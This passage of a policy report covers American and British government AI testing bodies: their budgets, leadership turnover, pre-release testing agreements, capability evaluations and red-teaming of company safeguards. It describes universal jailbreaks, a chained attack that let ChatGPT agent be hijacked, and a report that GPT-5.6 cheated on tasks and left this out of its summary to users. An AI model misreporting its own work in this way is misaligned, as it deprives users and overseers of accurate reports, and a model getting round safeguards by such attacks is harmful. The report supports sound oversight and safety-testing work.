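Members of both parties in Congress want to spend more. Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors the bill to write the centre into law, told Kratsios that the amount it needs "will be closer to $100 million a year". He had proposed that sum in an amendment to his own bill in June. According to FedScoop, he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources said instead that a House spending rule barred the bill from going above $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the senior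 Democrat on the committee, said that she would have voted for the larger sum.

Obernolte's figure is a judgement rather than a costing, but it is close to IFP's upper estimate and to what Britain spends. The $20 million now in the bill is less than IFP's estimate for a limited centre. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that $20 million would let the centre do much the same work as now, slightly better and on a slightly larger scale.

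The centre could get money from NIST's main research account as well as directly from Congress. The account holds roughly $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can choose how to spend about 70% of it. Moving 2% of the account to the centre would more than double the centre's appropriation, so its small budget is partly the result of choices within the Commerce Department.

### Three heads in four months

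Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on President Biden's economic policy staff, became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. She left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office, most likely because of the change of government. She later joined Anthropic.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a well-regarded former Anthropic researcher, became director of the centre, by then called CAISI, but he was removed after four days. The administration does not appear to have given a public reason. According to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House asked Burns to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company, with which it was in dispute.

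Past work in the AI industry did not in itself disqualify people from the centre, since Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, stayed. But Anthropic is one of the few companies where people learn to build and test frontier models. If the White House excludes former Anthropic employees from the top post, it loses some of the best-qualified candidates, and others may wonder whether their own past employers will also count against them.

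Chris Fall took over about a week after the Post's report. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and had spent most of his career managing government research, including as head of the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Just before joining CAISI, he was an adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. The Commerce Department said it chose him because he brought the "scientific leadership" that the country needed in testing frontier models (Financial Express, *Who is Chris Fall?*).

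On 20 July 2026 a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that Fall was resigning, three months after he started. The administration did not explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official indicated that everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was interim. The department's praise for Fall in April, as quoted, did not suggest this.

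Press reports described the circumstances of Fall's departure but did not establish a cause. He had taken part in talks with Anthropic that summer over the government's restrictions on its models. NDTV pointed out that the centre was not part of Gold Eagle, a White House programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department was. Fall might well have felt overlooked, but this is a guess about his motives.

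Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of the centre. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as director only two weeks earlier. Bennet reported that he was already considering candidates for the permanent post. In November the Associated Press found that the centre still had no permanent leader and that Raman was doing both jobs.

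Raman may not direct the centre's work, despite his formal position. In October, CNA relayed a report by The Information in which a senior Commerce official said that Secretary Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns was removed and Fall appointed. A White House official told The Information that the transfer of three senior staff was planned because poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

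The centre has already lost one of its two managers. In November the administration replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. A person familiar with the change told the Journal that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. It is not clear whether Davies will also take over his role in running the centre.

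## The testing agreements and the first joint tests of 2024

AI companies first accepted the idea of pre-release government testing in a loosely worded statement at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Since then, five developers have made formal agreements with the American centre, and AISI has agreements with several. These agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders rely on press releases, ministers' answers and whatever results the institutes publish.

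### What the companies promised at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, ten countries, the European Union and nine AI companies held a session on safety testing. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (with its subsidiary Google DeepMind), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's chair's record of the session, the participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Developers accepted responsibility for testing their own models, and governments for ensuring that outsiders evaluate the models developed in their countries, before and after release. Governments also planned to share the results, where they safely could, with countries where the models would be used.

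No document on record requires a company to hand over a model. The participants did not settle how early testers should get access, how long they should have it, or what a company should do about a bad result.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, described the outcome more boldly, announcing a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. He also welcomed the companies' decision to deepen the access they had already given Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. In a press release, the UK government described a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies that make them.

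Later accounts disagree about which companies had promised what. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, listed Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that had agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, names Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic instead. It also says that before the summit the government secured a firmer promise from the companies to give AISI their latest models before release. Neither version can be confirmed without a signed text.

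The record was also unclear about which government a company should deal with. Governments were to oversee the testing of models developed "within their countries", which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta meant the United States. But the participants added that other governments were still responsible for protecting their own citizens from the same models. An American company could therefore cite the first clause to turn AISI down, even though the second gave AISI grounds to insist.

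### Complaints about slow tests and missing access

Companies began to complain within three months. Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, relayed a Financial Times report that developers wanted AISI to speed up, and wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. People close to the companies pointed out that no law required the developers to change or delay a product because of a test.

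Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, replied on LinkedIn that the companies had agreed to government testing before release and that AISI was "putting that into practice". A government spokesperson said that testing was already under way and that ministers would expect companies to deal with any risks before launch. The companies' concern about timing was fair, because they could not plan a launch around a test of unknown length. But AISI was still building its tests. Its first milestone, set in the Bletchley record, was to have them ready for the models due in 2024.

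In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, was the only one of four leading developers to have given AISI access to models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving AISI any time to test it. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the story in its newsletter.

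Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should only have to comply with American rules. Others at the companies worried that tests might leak trade secrets or slow down releases. Meta's argument was consistent with the Bletchley wording on home governments, but by then the United States had agreed to work with Britain on testing.

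Some readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had broken any promise, and one suspected that Politico had misunderstood the Bletchley session. A reply in the same discussion concluded that there had probably been some verbal agreement, and that the companies had broken its spirit but had not broken a written commitment. This seems the best reading of the evidence. Clark and Meta objected to the difficulty of early testing and to the British claim on American companies, but neither is quoted as denying that an agreement existed.

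Anthropic changed its practice soon afterwards. Before it released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, AISI tested a near-final version and shared the results with the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers that AISI probably had only shallow access, because Anthropic did not advertise anything better. The post adds that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters.

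### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, which now trades as Z.ai. More companies signed later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

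The 16 signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be unacceptable, and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they also promised to test their models internally and externally, and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk. They all agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France.

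Under the Seoul agreements, a company may keep information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still give more detail to trusted bodies such as governments. This brought the companies closer to sharing documents with AISI, but Computer Weekly's account of the terms includes no promise to supply a model before release. When the magazine asked the British department about companies' reported failure to give access, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and did not answer the question.

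The commitments gave critics something definite to hold companies to. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking them (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety testing. TIME found that AISI had not had the model before its release (*60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with AISI. Both accounts can be true if it did so after the launch. In 2024 Google DeepMind had been the only developer reported to be cooperating, so a company that gives early access to one model may not give it to the next.

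### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced that it had signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. A memorandum of understanding is a statement of intent that is usually not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from each company before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

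This was more definite than anything in the Bletchley record, since named companies had agreed to give a named body access at a stated stage. But the public description leaves out most of what would show how good the access is:

- how many days the testers get
- whether they receive a version without safeguards
- whether they see the model's written reasoning or the company's own test results
- who decides what the institute may publish
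- how either side can end the agreement

The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their terms. On 5 May 2026, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, identified these partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither NIST nor the companies seem to have published the changes.

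NIST's 2024 announcement emphasised safety risks and ways to reduce them, while its 2026 announcement emphasised national security and a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The 2026 announcement also contains more about how testing works. Staff from across government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from different agencies that the centre convenes. NIST also wrote that the parties had kept the terms flexible so that they could respond quickly as AI advanced. AISI, which was to help with the feedback in 2024, does not appear in the 2026 announcement, though it may still have a role in the agreements themselves.

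With these additions, five developers had agreements with the centre. Meta, which had taken part in the Bletchley session, was not among the companies NIST had named.

Later that May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. NIST's announcement of 5 May is available on NIST's own site, and Transformer reported that summer that the centre was still testing frontier models, so the removal doesn't show that the agreements had ended. The text of the agreements has not been published, so a press release, which the government can take down, is almost the only evidence of what the companies agreed to.

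### AISI's agreements, and the one with Washington

The British government has disclosed less about AISI's testing agreements than NIST has about the American ones. In the accounts for the year to March 2026, DSIT reported that AISI had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers". The passage does not name the developers or give any terms.

Ministers have also made broader agreements with AI companies, which are easy to confuse with testing agreements. Meyer (2025) reported one with Anthropic in February 2025, when the institute changed its name. The agreement was mainly about using Anthropic's technology in public services.

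Parliament has had little success in finding out more. In January 2026 a member asked whether AISI had received the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament. Confirming a test could reveal that a company is about to launch a product, but that concern matters less once a model is on sale, as the models in the question were. Without an answer, Parliament cannot tell which companies are honouring their commitments.

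On 1 April 2024 the UK and US governments signed a memorandum to develop tests for the most advanced models together. According to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024), their two institutes would share information and exchange expert staff. The British institute, AISI, needed the agreement because most of the companies whose models it wanted to test were American. The American institute was only months old and could draw on British experience of running tests. By summer 2026, the publication Transformer thought AISI had been much better than the American institute at finding weaknesses in models.

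### The test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes' first joint pre-release test was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched on 22 October 2024. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the launch and published them on 19 November. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledged the test.

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and results. The tests covered biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. For comparison, the institutes used the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, all of which were already on the market.

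In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, following a procedure described in US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The testing software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it has done so far. The model reasons in writing and proposes a command, which the software runs on an isolated virtual computer. The software adds the output to the record, and the cycle repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. In the cyber tests the model had ten attempts at each task, and the institutes counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and try again.

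| Subject | Tester | Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, "technical non-expert" level | UK | 29 | 90% | 82% |
| Cyber, "apprentice" level | UK | 14 | 36% | 29% |
| Cyber, public competition problems | US | 40 | 32.5% | 35% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 9 | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 14, with general reasoning | 66% | 64% |
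| General reasoning | UK | 14, with software engineering | 47% | 35% |

The 57% in the fourth row is the model's average score over nine tasks, with five attempts at each, not the share of tasks it solved. In each task, the American testers gave the model a working machine-learning program and asked it to make the program better or faster. They set the unimproved program at 0% and the best human result at 100%. An attempt could take up to ten hours, though most finished within four.

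For biology, the US institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from a public set called LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks such as reading DNA sequences or finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The model did much worse than human experts on procedures, cloning and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences when it could write and run programs. AISI did not publish its own biology results.

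The American testers recognised that these multiple-choice questions give little information once a model matches the experts, and they suggested laboratory studies with real people as a better guide to how much a model helps. They had also tested ordinary research skills, with no questions about biological weapons.

AISI's 47 cyber tasks were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to get into a system and find a hidden string of text. Experts graded the tasks by the skill needed to solve them, from that of a person with no security training up to that of a well-resourced state. An apprentice on this scale has one to three years of professional experience. AISI had only a few tasks above that level and none at the two levels for states. The models failed all three tasks that AISI rated at practitioner level or above.

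AISI had developed 32 of the tasks privately, because a model may have seen the solutions to public ones in its training. The upgraded Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks, which could be because it had seen solutions to some of the public ones, but there were too few private tasks for AISI to be sure. The American test used 40 problems from public hacking competitions, and no model solved any that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

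Human specialists also examined a few of the failures. In one exercise, which involved redirecting victims to a false internet address, the model had failed all ten attempts on its own. With a specialist's guidance, it found every device on the network and made a correct plan, but it still could not carry it out. Examining failures this way shows how much a human partner would have to contribute, which a score out of 14 does not measure.

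Both institutes got round the version of the safeguards they tested by using known "jailbreaks", which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They described this as consistent with earlier research on other systems.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls its findings preliminary and says only that testing lasted "a limited period". It acknowledges that the institutes tested a pre-release version, so results for an updated one could differ. They also spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, so a determined user with more money might get more out of the model. The report also says that the institutes had tuned their agents to work well with the Sonnet models, which made the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair. It warns readers not to treat it as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

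### How uncertain one score is

The upgraded Sonnet solved five of AISI's 14 apprentice-level tasks (36%) and the earlier Sonnet solved four (29%). A difference of one task is only weak evidence of progress.

The institutes expressed this uncertainty as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For five successes out of 14, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate on tasks of this kind is about 16% to 61%, using the Wilson method, which suits small samples. If AISI had used a different set of 14 equally hard tasks, the earlier Sonnet could easily have come out ahead.

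The upgraded Sonnet was ahead by one task in the British test but behind by one in the American cyber test, where it solved 13 of the 40 public problems and the best comparison model solved 14. To detect a gap as small as the one between 29% and 36% with any confidence, a tester would need more than 300 tasks per model if each model faced a separate set, or fewer if both faced the same ones. The larger gap between the upgraded Sonnet and GPT-4o, which solved none of the 14 apprentice tasks, is probably real.

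The short testing window adds another source of error, which the standard error does not include. During the test, AISI's staff noticed that one of the agent's programming tools kept timing out and that the agent was mishandling the name of the target machine. They fixed both problems and the scores went up. They also found correct answers that the agent had submitted in the wrong format, and counted them by hand. With 14 tasks, losing one to a faulty tool lowers the score by seven points, as much as the difference between the two Sonnets.

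AISI also tried only one agent design, and the institutes expected users to find ways of improving the model's performance after release. The model could handle most beginner-level hacking tasks and some harder ones, but the tests did not establish how much more it could do.

### The test of OpenAI's o1

The institutes also tested o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. OpenAI had trained o1, unlike GPT-4o, to reason at length before it answered. NIST's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, describes the work as another joint test before release and is accompanied by a technical report. In the report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again set out their results separately. They covered biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development, but not safeguards, one of the four subjects in the Sonnet test.

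OpenAI wrote in its system card for o1, the developer's own report on the model's risks, that the two institutes had evaluated "a version of" the model before release, but that the results were "not included in this report". This wording leaves open how much the tested version differed from the one that went on sale. By 2026 companies were including more of AISI's work. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several weaknesses that AISI had discovered, but none found by the American centre.

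### How much testing has grown

AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024, a year after its launch (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Officials hoped to bring in more companies and expected that promised legislation would make this easier, but Parliament has not passed it. By March 2026, DSIT put the total at more than 30, so AISI had tested roughly as many models in those 16 months as in its first 12, even though it had grown. The extra staff probably put more effort into each model rather than testing more of them.

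The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST, including some of unreleased advanced models. This figure cannot be compared with AISI's, which counts models, because one model may go through several evaluations, before and after release. NIST did not publish a list, so it is unclear how many models the evaluations cover or how many took place before release.

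Testing has also become deeper, since the American centre can now work in classified settings and often gets models with reduced safeguards. But in June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The interruption of autumn 2026 showed that AISI could still lose its early access at short notice.

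## Testing the protections that companies build into their models

When the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they got round its safeguards with jailbreaks that were already public. Since then they have put much more effort into testing safeguards, mainly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies say they have changed their products because of what the government testers found.

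### How it differs from testing ability

In a capability evaluation, testers want the model to succeed, and they can often reuse the same tasks on the next model. In a safeguard test, they try to get past defences the company built to stop them, and they need a new approach each time those defences work. The result is an estimate of the skill and time an attacker would need. It goes out of date as soon as the company changes its defences or attackers learn something new.

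Developers usually build their defences in layers. They train the model to refuse and add separate monitoring programs, often called classifiers, which scan the conversation and block dangerous answers. They may also ban accounts that set off the monitors too often. Getting past one layer once is of little use to a serious criminal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that a damaging hacking operation takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the work rises steeply for an attacker who needs a new trick for each one. Testers therefore look for universal jailbreaks, which work unchanged on many forbidden requests. They also need someone who knows the subject, because a model that has stopped refusing may still give a useless answer.

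Testing safeguards benefits more from inside access than any other kind of testing does. Unlike outsiders, testers who can read the monitor's reasoning can tell which layer of protection caused a refusal. Outsiders who keep trying will probably also lose their accounts. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, so testers who also have a version without safeguards can check whether the jailbroken model performs as well as the unprotected one.

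Real attackers don't have this help. Inside access lets testers find more flaws in a given time, so the hours they report are probably fewer than an equally skilled outsider would need.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects.

CAISI tested how well ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user, protected users from attackers. Most safeguard tests are instead about stopping users from misusing a model. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the system's design, and the team attacked the product after its release in July 2025. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, they would have let an attacker take control of the computer systems that the agent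 could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

The team at first thought that other protections in the product made the two flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report but did not say whether CAISI had tested the fix.

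AISI's project was about biological misuse. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI's testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
- versions of the models with some of the protections removed
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of its monitoring models
- special configurations with some protections, including account bans, switched off

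The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked the system, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, or training its classifiers further. AISI also found gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material through without alerting the monitors, and OpenAI made a range of changes to close them.

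VentureBeat counted seven universal exploits in the testing of ChatGPT agent and called AISI's access to internal reasoning the real breakthrough. OpenAI had also asked 16 researchers with relevant doctorates to attack the product, and 16 of their 110 attempts exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds.

AISI tested the same system repeatedly, so its project gives the best evidence from 2025 that repairs held. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before the attack was ready.

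### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the two institutes' tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release.

Anthropic supplied systems with protections ranging from none to the full set. It also gave the testers its design documents, internal reports on safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, its detailed rules on forbidden content and the classifiers' live scores. The teams were in touch every day during critical periods.

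The company described five examples of what the testers found:

- It patched one group of weaknesses.
- It responded to a universal jailbreak that its standard detection had missed by restructuring its safeguards, so as to deal with the whole class of weakness.
- It improved its detection and filtering after two other findings.
- It was still using the fifth, a recent universal jailbreak, to improve its safeguards when it published the post.

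The restructuring is the most telling of these, because a company is unlikely to redesign its defences over a trivial problem or one its own staff were already handling. But Anthropic did not say which findings were CAISI's and which were AISI's, how long any of them took, or whether the testers had tried to break the new design.

Nearly all the public detail about these tests comes from the companies being tested, because the institutes left the details to them. AISI's short post *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' websites. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same for the American side, and credited CAISI's work with AISI for "concrete security improvements".

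### How long an expert needs

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems reliably gave forbidden information nearly as accurate as the answers of a similar model without safeguards.

The report's best-known figure compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's protections against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second system's protections took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at AISI, gave further figures in a talk that month. The table lists them alongside two later reports on OpenAI's models.

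| What the testers attacked | Expert time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems, six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes, then over 7 hours | AISI |
| One model, biological misuse against other harmful requests | About 5 hours against about 10 minutes | Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks* |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes to about 5 hours | Davies |
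| OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026 | About 6 hours | New York Times |
| GPT-5.6, cyber-attacks, July 2026 | Often "within hours" | OpenAI |

The 40-fold figure reflects a real gain, but it comes from one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The first test might also have taken hours if the company had closed a publicly known weakness. However, Davies pointed out that AISI's attackers improve with practice. A test of equal difficulty should therefore take them less time each year, so the defences may have improved by more than the test times indicate. Davies called expert time "a pretty rough metric" and said that his team was working on better ones.

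Protections differ between systems at the same date by nearly as much as they have improved over time. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 30 times as long to find as one for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the best defended took about ten times as long to jailbreak as the weakest. AISI attributed these differences to how much each company had invested in its defences and where it chose to use them. It found little sign that more capable models resist attack better. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

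The later figures are not a continuation of the 2025 series. The New York Times figure probably refers to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The GPT-5.6 figure is about cyber-attacks, which are harder to police than biology because defenders make many of the same requests as attackers. Experts' hours may also become a less useful measure of effort. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so some of the effort will be computing time.

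AISI has broken every system, but it argues in the Trends Report that the time this takes still matters. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls every year, so governments can't expect every such model to have good safeguards. But if the leading models are hard to misuse, the authorities and potential victims have longer to prepare before the same ability becomes cheap and widely available. On this argument, a defence that delays most criminals for a few months is worth having. AISI also cautions that its tests measure only whether a model complies, and that a novice might not be able to use the answer.

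### The 2026 system cards

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. It had given AISI much the same access as in 2025, including the exact wording of its policies, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber-attacks in every round, and some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking tests.

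OpenAI described its repairs more cautiously here than elsewhere in the card. Four private organisations had also attacked the system for more than a month, and OpenAI said it had dealt with all their findings before launch. It said only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. AISI expected further attacks to turn up similar jailbreaks. The individual repairs may have worked, but AISI was still able to find another jailbreak.

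OpenAI also published a test of one of its own fixes. Its automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The best attack from that search let the model solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI added protections, the model solved none of them with the same attack. OpenAI did not publish comparable figures for AISI's jailbreaks.

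The company's tests of its monitors fit AISI's results. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitors caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber conversations.

AISI also looked at whether monitors can catch misbehaviour by the model itself. GPT-5.6 sometimes cheated on tasks and left this out of its summary to the user, even though it called this cheating in its private reasoning. Monitors that could read this reasoning were much more reliable than those given only the model's actions.

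The GPT-5.6 card supports Transformer's claim that the 2026 cards credit AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with finding none. AISI's work appears in the card's sections on cyber-attacks, alignment, monitoring and safeguards. The other outside evaluations are by private or non-profit organisations, and CAISI has no section, even on the model's abilities. For Mythos and Fable, the claim relies on Transformer's reading of Anthropic's card.

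One of several possible innocent explanations is that CAISI was testing something else, as it had been a few months earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), CAISI tested the model's abilities in biology and cyber-attacks before release, while AISI tested its cyber abilities and its safeguards. CAISI found no broad increase in dangerous biological ability and a marginal increase in some hacking skills. A team that measures abilities with a version that seldom refuses will not normally find flaws in the safeguards. This explains why the GPT-5.5 card does not credit CAISI with finding any, but not why the next card does not mention CAISI at all.

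CAISI's findings may also have stayed private. The administration's June ban on publishing assessments applied to the centre's own reports, but it may have made OpenAI or the centre reluctant to discuss their work publicly a few weeks later. Companies also could not publish the results of classified tests.

The cards are therefore weak evidence that the American testers are less skilled. CAISI's 2025 attack on ChatGPT agent shows that they can find serious flaws, and Anthropic credited both institutes that year. CAISI has far fewer staff than AISI and several other duties, so it would probably find fewer flaws even if its testers were equally skilled. The cards do show that by July 2026 the public could see much less of CAISI's work.

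### What the companies control

AISI's findings are good evidence of expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to play down flaws in their own products, yet both confirmed AISI's reports and changed their systems in response. The easiest break-ins show little about the testers' skill, since anyone could have used the public weakness that opened one system in 10 minutes. The new jailbreak that took seven hours is better evidence, as is AISI's success against GPT-5.6, on which OpenAI had spent much effort of its own. But OpenAI did not state whether AISI's rounds came before or after its other repairs, so the card does not show that AISI found flaws that everyone else had missed.

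The objection to this testing is that the company decides what outsiders test, what it repairs and what the public learns. In the 2025 project, AISI tested for biological misuse as defined by OpenAI's policies. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI used malicious requests supplied by OpenAI when it found a universal jailbreak for cyber-attacks in GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on all of them, so OpenAI's choice of requests did not make the model look safer. But a harmful use that is missing from a company's list may go untested.

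The companies' control over repairs and disclosure matters more. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities which companies had addressed before release, according to Parallel Parliament. He gave no figure for those they had not addressed. OpenAI's published account of its GPT-5.6 safeguards is a summary of an internal report that leaves out details that might help attackers. The precaution is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether the company also left out details that were merely embarrassing.

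These limits do not make the published findings less credible, because a company that wanted to look good would be unlikely to invent flaws in its own product. But they do make the record one-sided. It probably overrepresents flaws that companies fixed, so it is better evidence that AISI can find weaknesses than that its work makes products safe. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though AISI expected to find more jailbreaks.

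AISI adds to the problem by leaving companies' names out of its own figures. The Trends Report does not identify the system whose protections were broken in 10 minutes or the one that took seven hours, because AISI did not intend the report to compare particular models or developers. Naming the weaker systems would help attackers choose a target, and AISI might lose the access its work depends on. But without the names, a hospital or bank choosing between AI products can't learn from AISI which companies have protected theirs well.

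## The cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

The harm a broken safeguard allows depends on what the model can do. In the 2024 joint test, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed every hacking task that AISI rated above apprentice level. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

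### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Those tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, which test one skill at a time. A real break-in involves dozens of steps across several machines and can take human experts days or weeks. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

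AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, so their number is a rough measure of the computing used. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

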